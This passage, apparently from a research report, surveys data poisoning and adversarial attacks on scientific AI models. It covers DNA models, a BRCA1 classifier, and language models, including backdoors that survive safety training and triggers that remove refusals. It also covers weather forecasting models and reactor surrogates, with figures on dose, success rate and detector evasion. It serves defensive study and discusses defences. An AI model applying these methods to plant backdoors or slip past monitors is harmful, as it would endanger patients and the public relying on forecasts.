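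| Poisoned windows | Share of all windows (%) | Success with the exact trigger (%) | Success with a natural near match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 516 | 1.03 | 0.0 | About 0 |
| 860 | 1.72 | 11.8 | About 0 |
| 1,720 | 3.44 | 76.0 | About 0 |
| 2,579 | 5.16 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| 3,439 | 6.88 | 91.4 | 5.2 |
| 6,878 | 13.76 | 95.6 | 18.8 |
| 17,196 | 34.39 | 99.6 | 32.0 |

The attack's success jumped between 860 and 1,720 poisoned windows. The model never produced the planted DNA from prompts that had neither the trigger nor a near match. The near matches came from real human DNA and differed from the trigger by up to five letters. At the lower doses, near matches had almost no effect, so an attacker would have to put the exact trigger into the user's input or wait for it to appear there. At higher doses, near matches would sometimes activate the backdoor without the attacker's involvement, which could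 harm users but would also make the backdoor easier to discover.

Outsiders would find it hard to change 1,720 of 50,000 records if the laboratory compared its dataset with a trusted copy of ClinVar. An insider who edited the windows after that comparison would find it much easier.

### Flipping the labels of cancer-gene variants

Another experiment changed only the labels, not the DNA. Some variants of the BRCA1 gene greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The researchers used Evo 2 to turn 3,644 single-letter variants into numerical descriptions, then trained a simple classifier to predict which variants stop the gene from working. The correct labels came from earlier laboratory experiments.

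The measure of accuracy was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful variant a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The attack flipped labels only in the gene's BRCT region, which contains 1,736 of the variants.

| BRCT labels flipped (%) | Share of all labels (%) | AUROC in the BRCT region |
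|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.849 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 0.826 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 0.817 |
| 40 | 19.1 | 0.793 |
| 60 | 28.6 | 0.732 |
| 80 | 38.1 | 0.576 |
| 100 | 47.6 | 0.415 |

The classifier was fairly robust. Flipping 10% of the region's labels, or about 174, lowered the AUROC by only 0.023. The AUROC fell below chance only when the attacker flipped more than 80% of the region's labels. Flipping all of them, or about 48% of the labels in the whole dataset, lowered it to 0.415.

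The classifier's results look more like guessing than like a rule learned in reverse, although Koilakos and colleagues conclude that it had reversed the rule and would give doctors confidently wrong advice. A classifier that reversed every ranking in the region would score 1 − 0.849 = 0.151, but this one scored 0.415, which is much closer to guessing. Most of the region's variants also received middling risk scores, not confident ones. A doctor could still miss a dangerous variant, but the failure would be easier to notice than if the classifier were confidently wrong.

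### How realistic the experiments are

The pre-training results come from models much smaller than the ones scientists use. The Evo 2 variant was trained on 23.6 billion letters, and the full model on about 370 times as many. Nobody seems to have published a test of this attack on the pre-training of a full-size DNA model.

The planted DNA was also conspicuous. A biologist would quickly notice a long, repetitive output, and a simple filter could remove many such sequences from the training data, though natural genomes contain repeats too. Koilakos and colleagues call their simplest version an easy baseline. They did not demonstrate a backdoor that made a small, believable change to a gene, which would be far more dangerous.

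The same research group has since partly answered this objection. Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, planted three sequences of different lengths and structures in protein models with 300 million parameters. In one of the two model designs, all three sequences needed a similar number of poisoned examples, so repetitive sequences are probably not essential to the attack. But every planted sequence was still fixed in advance, and teaching a model to make plausible errors suited to each new gene could be much harder.

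The DNA experiments differ from a real attack mainly because the researchers controlled the training data. They put poison into the training windows and concentrated it near the end of training, which left little clean data afterwards to weaken the backdoor. They acknowledge that an attack with different timing might need more poison. A real attacker would have to get sequences into an archive and then have a developer select them for training. The small Evo 2 model trained on only 1.8% of its available data, so an attacker would have needed to plant about 560,000 poisoned windows for the model to train on 10,000 of them.

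### Whether the count or the share matters

The danger to large models depends heavily on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned samples or a fixed share of the data. If an attack on the full Evo 2 needed 0.6% of its 8.8 trillion training letters, that would be about 53 billion letters, or 6.4 million windows of 8,192 letters. If it needed only as many windows as the small model had seen at that point, that would be about 10,000. An attacker might be able to submit 10,000 windows without anyone noticing, but would struggle to do so with 6.4 million.

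The best evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from text models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

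Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to stop refusing requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. This is worrying for developers who expect a larger dataset to dilute any poison. However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and there is no reason to expect 250 to be the right number for every attack.

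Timing also mattered in the protein experiments. When poison made up a steady 1% of the data, the backdoors began to work in most tests after 5,000 to 12,500 poisoned examples. When the researchers concentrated the poison towards the end of training, one backdoor reached that point after 200, and the poison never exceeded 0.1% of the data. Koilakos and colleagues suggest that a model learns the association faster once it has had more training. An attacker who can influence the last data a model is trained on, such as a late update from an archive, may therefore need far fewer poisoned examples.

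Some attacks have no trigger and aim to make a model worse in general. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates this damage to the poisoned share of the data. The difference from trigger attacks makes sense, because a rare trigger has few natural examples to compete with, while false or random text competes with all the correct text on the same subject in the training data. The exposure ratio is similar in that it compares the poison with the competing evidence rather than with the whole dataset.

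Poisoning a model with medical misinformation doesn't require a trigger. In the *Nature Medicine* study that Argonne's team cites, Alber and colleagues replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the 2,000 articles containing these claims cost $5 to generate and that the resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content. The false claims were probably a much larger share of the training text about vaccines. The effect was far smaller than that of a working backdoor.

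The question remains open for DNA. A direct test, affordable with small models, would increase the clean data while keeping the number and timing of poisoned windows the same.

### From the internet to the training set

Poisoned data is cheap to generate and can be cheap to place in a training set. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) recounts a calculation by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could control 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60. That price depends on buying expired web domains that host some of the images, so it doesn't apply to GenBank, which stores the sequences themselves.

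Most planted text never reaches a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often comments posted on random web pages would end up in training data. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section. Software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those got through the developers' filters. At these rates, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker who needed 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

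No equivalent estimate seems to exist for the chance that a poisoned sequence submitted to a DNA archive survives into a model's training data. Such an estimate would be more useful to a laboratory than another measurement of how much poisoned data a model can tolerate, because that chance could easily change the difficulty of an attack a hundredfold. Archive staff could measure it by submitting harmless marked sequences to a test copy of their system.

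### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training comes from Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained backdoors into language models and then applied standard safety methods, including adversarial training. The backdoors survived, especially in larger models. However, the researchers planted them by fine-tuning, which gave them more control than an outsider who poisons public text would have.

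Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for models with up to 4 billion parameters, then trained them on only clean data to be agents that run computer commands. In the largest model, the backdoor still produced the attacker's command for 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts, depending on the trigger. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so the rate for a single attempt was lower.

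Reducing the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 cut the success rate to 1.4%. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents to produce a much stronger effect. Implanting a complex behaviour that has to survive further training evidently takes more poisoned documents than making a model output gibberish. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, but the model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

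The studies disagree about whether larger models retain more of the poison's effect. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one company over another. Clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in one with 709 million. A general preference may be easier to overwrite than a rule tied to a specific trigger, because ordinary training data contains many more examples relevant to the preference.

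DNA models don't usually receive safety training, but laboratories often fine-tune them. Koilakos and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives fine-tuning on clean DNA. A laboratory that fine-tunes a downloaded model should assume that a backdoor could survive, particularly with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged.

### Defences

Koilakos and colleagues recommend tracking the provenance of training data, checking that nobody has altered it, and searching it for suspicious sequences, but they tested none of these defences. One promising search would look for unrelated genomes in which the same long stretch of DNA follows the same short motif, because their attack depends on that repetition. The search would also flag natural elements that copy themselves around genomes, so biologists would have to review the results.

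Some defences for text don't transfer well to DNA models. Graf and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite the training data removed unnatural strings, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. DNA has no equivalent, since changing the letters of a gene may change what it does. Alber and colleagues compared a medical model's answers with a knowledge graph (a database of established facts and the links between them). *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* reports that this could catch around nine-tenths of the harmful content. A laboratory could similarly compare a DNA model's predictions with experimental results, but only for the small fraction of genes studied in enough detail.

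Extra training on clean data can help. Souly and colleagues found that it gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, although the speed varied with how they had added the poison. The extra training would be expensive for a large model, and a laboratory that didn't know the trigger couldn't tell when the backdoor was gone.

Laboratories could also check what the model produces. Hu and colleagues recommend screening an agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is. For a DNA model, software could flag any output with a perplexity close to 1. This would raise many false alarms, because Evo 2 also produces highly predictable, repetitive DNA when no one has tampered with it, but a person could review the flagged sequences before anyone ordered the physical DNA.

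Testing each subgroup separately is the easiest defence against an attack like the one on BRCA1. When the researchers flipped every BRCT label, the AUROC for the whole gene fell from 0.886 to 0.661, which staff might blame on noisy data. Separate tests would have shown that the score fell by 0.434 in the BRCT region but by only 0.058 in the RING region, where the labels were correct. *Genotypic Triggers* (2026) describes a similar danger in models that design antimicrobial peptides, which are short protein fragments that kill microbes. Poisoning can concentrate the harm in one group of people while the model remains useful for its normal purpose, so an average over all patients could hide the harm.

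Subgroup tests need labels that the attacker couldn't access. The BRCA1 researchers trained on corrupted labels but measured accuracy against the originals. A laboratory that took its test set from the same corrupted database would be scoring the classifier against wrong answers, and might conclude that it worked reasonably well. Small subgroups also give noisier results, so a test by region could easily miss the loss of 0.023 from flipping 10% of the labels.

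These tests are much weaker against backdoors, because the evaluator has to choose the subgroups in advance. One of the triggers is 19 letters long, and there are about 275 billion DNA sequences of that length. Even if each test covered a sequence and every version of that sequence with one letter changed, checking them all would take almost 5 billion tests.

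## Changing the inputs of AI weather forecasts

An attacker who can't reach a model's training data may still be able to change the data it receives in use. Weather models are a good test case because their inputs come from many instruments run by many organisations. Researchers have made small, computed changes to the inputs of public AI models, causing them to forecast hurricanes and heatwaves that were not coming and to miss real ones. A real attacker would face obstacles that these experiments left out.

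### From observations to a forecast

An AI weather model starts from a grid that covers the globe, with values for temperature, wind, pressure and other variables at each point. Instruments rarely sit on grid points, so forecasters combine readings from land stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites into a best estimate of the current state, a step called data assimilation. The model predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later, uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats until it reaches the day being forecast.

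Data assimilation weighs new readings against the background, a short forecast made from earlier data. For a single temperature, the estimate is

x = b + K(y − b), where K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

Here b is the background, y is the reading, and σ_b and σ_o are their typical errors. Suppose the background is 18 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer with a typical error of 2 °C reads 20 °C. K is then 1/5 and the estimate is 18.4 °C. An attacker who raised the reading by another degree would raise the estimate by only 0.2 °C. Quality-control rules also reject readings that differ too much from their neighbours or from the expected value.

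Satellites supply nearly 90% of the assimilated data, according to *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025). The United States, Europe, China and others run these satellites. False data could enter at an instrument, during transmission or at a ground station, and a country could falsify the data from its own satellite.

Attackers have already interfered with weather data. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) recounts that intruders disrupted satellite data from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) in 2014. More recently, French authorities investigated suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris, after unusual spikes coincided with profitable bets on the weather.

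### The attack on FourCastNet

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts 20 variables on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. Two of the five authors work at Lawrence Livermore. Their attack searches for the change to the initial state that brings the forecast as close as possible to a false one chosen in advance:

minimise ‖φ_T(Z₀ + δ) − t_adv‖²

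Z₀ is the initial state, δ is the change, φ_T is the model's forecast for time T, and t_adv is the false forecast. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two forecasts. In the main test, T was 24 hours and the false forecast was the weather for 120 hours ahead, so a perfect attack would make the model's forecast for tomorrow match the weather five days away. The attack is white-box and uses the model's gradient to improve δ in many small steps.

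A meteorologist would easily notice an unrestricted change, so the researchers added four limits:

- **Variables.** The attack changes only chosen variables, in this case the temperature two metres above the ground.
- **Region.** A mask cancels any change outside a chosen area. The test used a block of 50 by 75 degrees covering South America.
- **Size.** The search incurs a penalty if a variable exceeds the highest value it reached in a five-day forecast.
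- **Smoothness.** A second penalty discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring points.

The first two limits are strict, but the search can exceed the others if the gain outweighs the penalty. The size limit is also loose because it applies to the highest value anywhere on the map, so it would allow a Saharan temperature in Patagonia.

When the attack had no limits, the 24-hour forecast was closer to the false weather than to the true weather. Changing only the temperature had a similar effect. The regional attack altered the forecast for South America but didn't reproduce the chosen temperatures, perhaps because the model mixes in information from neighbouring areas, which dilutes a local change. Without the smoothness penalty, the change was an obvious patch. Most of this evidence is maps of single cases. The paper gives no success rate, so it shows that such an attack is possible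 but not how often it would work.

### Random noise and computed noise

FourCastNet's developers had found that it tolerates random noise. When they added noise of 0.3 standard deviations to every input value, the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the original forecast. Arif and colleagues' computed changes had a much larger effect, although their total size was only 0.105 times that of the noise in the regional attack and 0.565 times in the temperature attack. Computed changes add up, while random ones mostly cancel, as in the linear model described earlier.

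These ratios make the changes look smaller than they were. They compare totals over all 20.8 million input values, but the regional attack changed only 60,000 of them. To reach 0.105 of the noise's total size, the typical change to each affected value must have been

0.105 × 0.3 × √(20,764,800 / 60,000) ≈ 0.59 standard deviations

which is about twice the random noise. The same calculation gives 0.76 for the temperature attack. If the model scales temperature in the usual way, by its variation over the whole globe, one standard deviation is roughly 20 °C. The typical change would then be more than 10 °C, which forecasters would surely notice.

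Averaging many noisy forecasts removes much of the noise's effect, which also weakens the evidence on random noise. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* by changing FourCastNet's inputs by about 5%, either at random or in a direction computed from the gradient. The computed change produced larger errors and false wind patterns that the random change did not produce. Random and computed noise therefore do differ in their effects, even though Arif and colleagues' changes were probably too large to escape notice.

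### False storms in GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues used much smaller changes to attack GenCast, a Google model that makes each prediction by gradually turning random noise into a weather map. GenCast produces several forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes, and an attack has to work whatever the starting noise. Calculating the gradient through every step takes too much computing power, so the researchers used a shorter approximation of the process.

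The attack could increase the noise in the initial state by at most 0.25%. This limit seems to refer to the total noise, so the changes themselves were probably up to 7% of the normal error. Independent errors add as squares, so changes that are a fraction r of the normal error raise the total by √(1 + r²) − 1, which is about 0.25% when r is 0.07. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) repeated the attack with a limit of 0.07, which fits this reading.

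The paper estimates that the attack is equivalent to tampering with less than 0.1% of the measurements, which is less than one polar-orbiting satellite supplies. This is only an estimate because the researchers changed the finished grid, all over the globe, rather than any satellite readings. They argued that one of about 100 satellites could plausibly add that much noise.

Researchers chose 100 large cities and a random date in 2022 for each, then changed the forecast's initial state two days before that date. A forecast counted as extreme if it passed a threshold based on the top 1% of yearly maximum deviations from normal.

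| False event | Average extra noise needed (%) | Average increase at the 0.25% limit | Attacks detected under ideal conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High wind | About 0.08 | 30.7 m/s | 3.07 |
| Heat | About 0.08 | 24.6 °C | 2.96 |
| Heavy rain | Under 0.05 | 221 mm in 12 hours | 0.20 |

This is much stronger evidence than the FourCastNet maps because it averages over many places and dates. The evidence on hiding real events is more illustrative, with three historical cases. The attack removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the forecast and moved Hurricane Katrina's landfall (2005) away from New Orleans. It also hid the 2006 European heatwave, but made the forecast so cold, at 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, that a forecaster would have questioned it.

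### Whether a detector could catch the changes

The detection test gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the normal error in the initial state never changes and that the defender knows it exactly. Even so, a chi-square test, which checked whether the total variance was too high, caught at most 3.1% of the attacks. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection isn't a viable defence.

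That conclusion is too broad, because the test measured only the amount of noise, not its pattern. Ueyama and colleagues repeated the attack on 219 extreme-rain events and found that the largest changes were high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain forms mainly in its lower and middle layers. The attack removed 95% of the rain from the target areas, and in some cases none of it reappeared nearby. A detector for physically strange patterns might do much better than the chi-square test.

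Deng and colleagues' work on cyclones supports this. They changed the inputs of GraphCast, another Google model, to move the predicted tracks of ten major storms. Their first detector learned the main patterns in clean inputs and flagged any input that didn't fit them. It caught three of the ten attacks at a threshold that would also flag about 5% of clean inputs. After they adjusted it using examples of the attack, it caught eight. Neither version caught any at the strictest threshold. The changes could be as large as three standard deviations, so they were probably easier to find than those in the GenCast study. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to avoid it.

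The same study found a limit on how far an attack can move a storm. For Hurricane Zeta (2020), the attack produced false tracks that were on average 180 or 240 km from the original forecast, but it failed to produce tracks 480 or 755 km away. In the 755 km case, the original track still disappeared. Hiding a storm may therefore be easier than moving it a long way. This is worrying because a missed warning can lead to more deaths than a false one.

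### Obstacles for a real attacker

These attacks assume white-box access. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) defend this assumption in *FABLE* by noting that the developers of GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet, Aurora and Prithvi WxC have published their models. A weather agency could make the attacks much harder by keeping its own version private. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that 1,000 queries to a system that makes a forecast every 12 hours would take about 500 days. An attacker could instead develop the attack on a public model and hope that it also worked on the private one.

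Data assimilation is a more serious obstacle. Both studies changed the finished grid, so neither shows that false readings would survive the assimilation process that produces it. In the earlier example, a reading would have to be wrong by 5 °C to move the estimate by 1 °C, and an error that large is more likely to fail quality control. The attacker would also have to keep supplying false readings, because new forecasts replace old ones. Imgrund and colleagues argue that repeated updates could help the attacker, since assimilation carries past errors forward and small changes could build up over several days. They also expect future AI models to work directly from raw observations, which would let an attacker compute the best change to each reading. The most useful next experiment would be to pass false satellite readings through a full assimilation system.

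Forecasters can also compare several models. In Ueyama and colleagues' examples, changes computed for GenCast also reduced GraphCast's rain forecast in India and Brazil, but not by enough in Japan. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) provides indirect evidence from attempts to improve forecasts. Initial states optimised for GraphCast cut its error by 86% on average, but cut the error of Pangu-Weather, another AI model, by at most 21%. Much of the benefit was evidently specific to GraphCast, and the harm from an attack may also be specific to the model it was designed for.

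However, when Vonich and Hakim accepted only changes to the initial state that improved both models' forecasts, the gap between the models' gains shrank from 64% to 10%. An attacker could probably use the same approach to fool two public models at once, so a private model would be a better check.

### The atmosphere's own sensitivity

The real atmosphere is also sensitive to small changes (the butterfly effect). If a computed change would really have produced a hurricane, a model that predicts one is working correctly and only the data is wrong. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) describes some evidence for this view from a study of Cyclone Xynthia, in which an AI model's sensitivities over 36 hours closely resembled those of a physics-based model.

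Other evidence suggests that AI models respond to small changes differently from how the atmosphere does. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) notes that Pangu-Weather doesn't reproduce the rapid early growth of tiny errors. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that GraphCast damps small errors before they grow. These models can therefore be not sensitive enough to random errors but still vulnerable to errors that an attacker computes. The strange patterns that Ueyama and colleagues found also suggest that the GenCast attack relies partly on flaws in the model.

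To settle the question, researchers could find the most harmful change to a physics-based model's inputs under the same limits and compare the effects. Methods for this kind of search already exist. Vonich and Hakim cite studies from the 1990s in which researchers looked for the changes to initial conditions that would most reduce a physics-based model's 48-hour error.

### A physics-based model as a check

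Forecasters can check an AI forecast by running a physics-based model from the same initial state and comparing the results. The physics-based model calculates the weather from equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture, so a change that exploits a flaw in the AI model should affect it less. Ueyama and colleagues explain that the physics-based model needs a balanced initial state, in which the variables are consistent with one another, and that an unbalanced change may die out quickly. They leave this comparison to future work, so it is unclear how well the check would work.

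Imgrund and colleagues consider running a physics-based model only when the AI model predicts an extreme event. That would miss hidden storms, because a forecast of calm weather wouldn't trigger the check. Running both models every time avoids this problem but loses much of the reduction in computing that the AI model provides.

A disagreement between the AI and physics-based forecasts wouldn't prove an attack, since AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) warns against assuming the physics-based model is right. The two forecasts could also agree during an attack, because both models use the same observations and a physically realistic false storm could appear in both. Forecasters could investigate a suspicious storm by repeating the assimilation, leaving out one major data source at a time. If the storm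 disappeared when they left out a particular satellite, they would know which data to examine.

Imgrund and colleagues advise delaying large-scale use of AI weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted. NOAA and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts were preparing to adopt such models when the paper appeared. That condition is very hard to meet, because global forecasts depend on satellites from many countries, and using only trusted ones could make forecasts worse. If an AI model gives better warnings, delaying its use also leaves people with worse ones. The findings are a better reason to keep physics-based models running than to keep AI models out of use.

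### Molecules, wings and nuclear matter

Zhang and colleagues also compared random and computed noise in other fields. One test used a neural network that predicts the energy of a methane molecule and the forces on its atoms. Zhang's team moved the atoms by about 1% and, because this changes the true energy, rightly recalculated the energy and forces with VASP, a standard quantum-mechanics program. The network's errors were severe, especially for computed changes, but it had been trained on only 160 arrangements of the atoms.

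One test of a model of airflow around a wing moved points on the wing's surface by 3%. The error in the predicted pressure generally stayed below 10% with random changes, but it was almost always higher with computed changes and reached 20% in some cases.

The exception was a model of nuclear matter at extreme temperatures, where random noise sometimes did more harm than computed noise. That model has a single input, so a computed attack can't combine many small effects.

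### Reactor surrogates

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested models of a heat exchanger of a kind studied for advanced nuclear reactors. The models use 102 inputs (the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat at 100 points along the wall) to predict pressure and velocity throughout the exchanger, with a normal error of about 1.5%. The black-box attack replaced a few inputs with other values from their ordinary range and took about two minutes per case. It succeeded if the prediction changed by more than 30%.

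| Model | Effective number of sensitive inputs | Success with 1 input changed (%) | With 3 inputs (%) | With 10 inputs (%) | Largest change in the prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 8.6 | 22.6 | 62.3 | 47.7 |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 24.5 | 25.2 | 29.6 | 37.0 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 | 62.8 |

Random replacements rarely worked. With three inputs changed, they succeeded against S-DeepONet 1% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the attack.

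The second column measures how concentrated a model's sensitivity is:

d = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s measures how strongly the output responds to one input. The value of d ranges from 1, when only one input matters, to 102, when all 102 matter equally. A low d helps an attacker who can change only a few inputs, but the strength of the response matters too. POD-DeepONet has the lowest d, yet it resisted larger attacks fairly well because it builds every prediction from 32 standard patterns, which limits how wrong the prediction can be.

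Roy and colleagues emphasise that changing less than 1% of the inputs can cause errors of 37–63% without detection, but no single attack did all of this. One input is just under 1% of the total, and no single-input attack changed a prediction by more than 40%. Every successful single-input attack passed a standard check for unusual outputs, but at most 28% of successful attacks on three or more inputs passed it.

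They also measured the change from the model's original prediction, not from the correct answer for the new inputs. If the fluid really flowed faster, the pressure would change too, so part of the "error" is the right response to a false reading. The false reading would still mislead an operator, but it would also make a conventional simulation give a wrong answer. For three of the four models, all the successful single-input attacks changed the fluid's speed or temperature, so duplicate sensors for those two quantities would be a cheap and effective defence.

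### Adversarial training, purification and certified robustness

Adversarial training is harder for weather models than for image classifiers, because altering the input atmosphere may change the correct forecast. A model trained not to respond to the alteration might also fail to respond to the early signs of a real storm. A physics-based model could compute the correct forecasts for altered inputs, but slowly. Using the GenCast attack throughout training could also multiply the computing by about 50, because the attack takes 50 steps per example. Imgrund and colleagues think this is probably too much. Fine-tuning a finished model on some altered examples would take less computing.

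Purification cleans an input before it reaches the forecasting model. A common method adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the type of model GenCast is based on. Los Alamos researchers developed a version called LoRID, which repeats this process and uses tensor factorisation to keep only the main patterns in the data. They tested it on photographs. In weather data, purification might remove small but real features, such as a cyclone that is just forming. An attacker who knows how the purifier works can also design a perturbation that it fails to remove.

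Certified robustness goes further by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, runs the model many times with random noise added to the input and takes the majority answer to a question such as whether the wind will reach hurricane force. If a fraction p of the runs agree and the noise has standard deviation σ, the answer is safe from any perturbation of total size less than

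R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.3 and 99% agreement, the guaranteed limit R is 0.3 × 2.33 = 0.70. The smaller of the two restricted attacks on FourCastNet had a total size of about 0.105 × 0.3 × √20,764,800 = 144, roughly 200 times that limit. Imgrund and colleagues noted in 2025 that no certifiably robust weather models were available yet.

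The guarantee is more useful for a model with few inputs. In the heat exchanger, the same R would cover one false reading off by up to 0.7 standard deviations, although noise on all 102 inputs would make the predictions less precise. Roy and colleagues suggest combining models of different designs, because only 2–36% of their single-input attacks also worked on another model. They haven't tested this defence, and those attacks targeted one model at a time. An attacker who knew the whole combination could target all of its models together.

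## Testing centres at Oak Ridge and Lawrence Livermore

Most of the attacks described so far came from researchers who picked a public model and published what they found. A laboratory that has trained its own model, or an electricity company that has bought one, needs someone to attack that model before people rely on it. Two DOE laboratories do such testing. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, has run a research centre for AI security since 2023. In April 2026 Lawrence Livermore launched Mjölnir, a testbed where energy companies can upload their models.

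### Oak Ridge's Center for AI Security Research

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) opened in September 2023 to study weaknesses in AI systems, build tools for testing them and advise federal agencies. The laboratory's *ORNL launches Center for AI Security Research* names the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Department of Homeland Security as early partners and lists four initial fields: cybersecurity, biometrics (such as face recognition), the analysis of satellite and map data, and nuclear nonproliferation. The centre now also works with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*.

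CAISER's remit has since grown. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes assessments that cover hardware, software, data suppliers and the people involved, as well as the model. The centre also tests AI for drones and for international nuclear monitoring. Its listed fields do not include genomics, weather or materials, so a laboratory with a model in one of those fields would probably have to supply much of the scientific expertise itself.

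### Lantern and attacks tuned by hand

Researchers usually measure an attack by running it with the same settings on thousands of images. A real attacker may need only one altered image to succeed and can keep adjusting the attack until it does. *Lantern* (Young, Brogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that Oak Ridge built to imitate this kind of attacker. The user picks a model, uploads an image, chooses an attack and its settings, and can draw a mask to confine the changes to one area. Lantern displays the original image, the altered one and the difference between them, and the user can then change the settings and try again. The attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library with more than 30 attacks of this type.

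Repeated tuning can make an attack much more successful. Suppose an attack with fixed settings succeeds on 20% of images. An attacker who tried ten different settings on each image would succeed on 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of them if the attempts were independent. Some images resist every setting, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 20%.

Young and colleagues demonstrate two attacks. In the first, they tried to make a model mistake a minivan for a sports car by changing only the area around the bumper. They call the attack successful but also say the model classified the altered picture as a minivan, which is presumably a slip. In the second, they attacked the face-recognition model ArcFace. With the default attack, the noise was obvious once the limit on the changes rose above 0.1. Tuning the settings made the attack subtler and more effective.

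Neither demonstration measures how much tuning helps on average, and Young and colleagues suggest adding tools that give more quantitative results. Lantern would also need adapting for much scientific data, because people can't see at once whether a table of air pressures has been altered, as they can with a face. Lantern covers only changes to a model's inputs, so it can't find poisoned training data or leaks.

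### Photon and 60,000 prompts an hour

CAISER's director, Edmon Begoli, told GovCIO Media & Research that people need months to assess a model, while an agency may want to deploy it within a month. The centre aims to shorten testing with Photon, which runs many attacks at once on Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. *ORNL Develops Photon Framework to Detect AI Vulnerabilities at Scale* (Jamison, 2026) reports that Photon can try about 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour.

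Even if all 60,000 prompts failed, the true success rate could be as high as 3/60,000, or 1 in 20,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 20,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and could then reuse the prompt that worked. The calculation also assumes that the attacker's prompts resemble Photon's. If Photon's prompts were all variations on ten ideas, the results would be weak evidence about attacks based on other ideas.

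Oak Ridge does not seem to have published Photon's results for any named model.

### Oak Ridge's studies of text and image models

Oak Ridge has published results on smaller models. *A Compound Data Poisoning Technique with Significant Adversarial Effects* (2024) attacked sentiment classifiers, which judge whether a text such as a product review is positive or negative. The attacker changes the labels of some training examples, a well-known method called label flipping, and also inserts a carefully selected piece of text, which the study calls an artefact, into the training data. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time when the researchers poisoned only 0.5% of the training set, which would be 250 reviews in a set of 50,000.

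The artefact probably explains why so little poisoned data was enough. In the BRCA1 experiment, flipping nearly ten times that share of the labels hardly affected the classifier, because correct labels for similar variants offset the false ones. Few correctly labelled examples contain a rare piece of text, so the model can easily learn to connect that text with the wrong label. The text then works much like a backdoor trigger.

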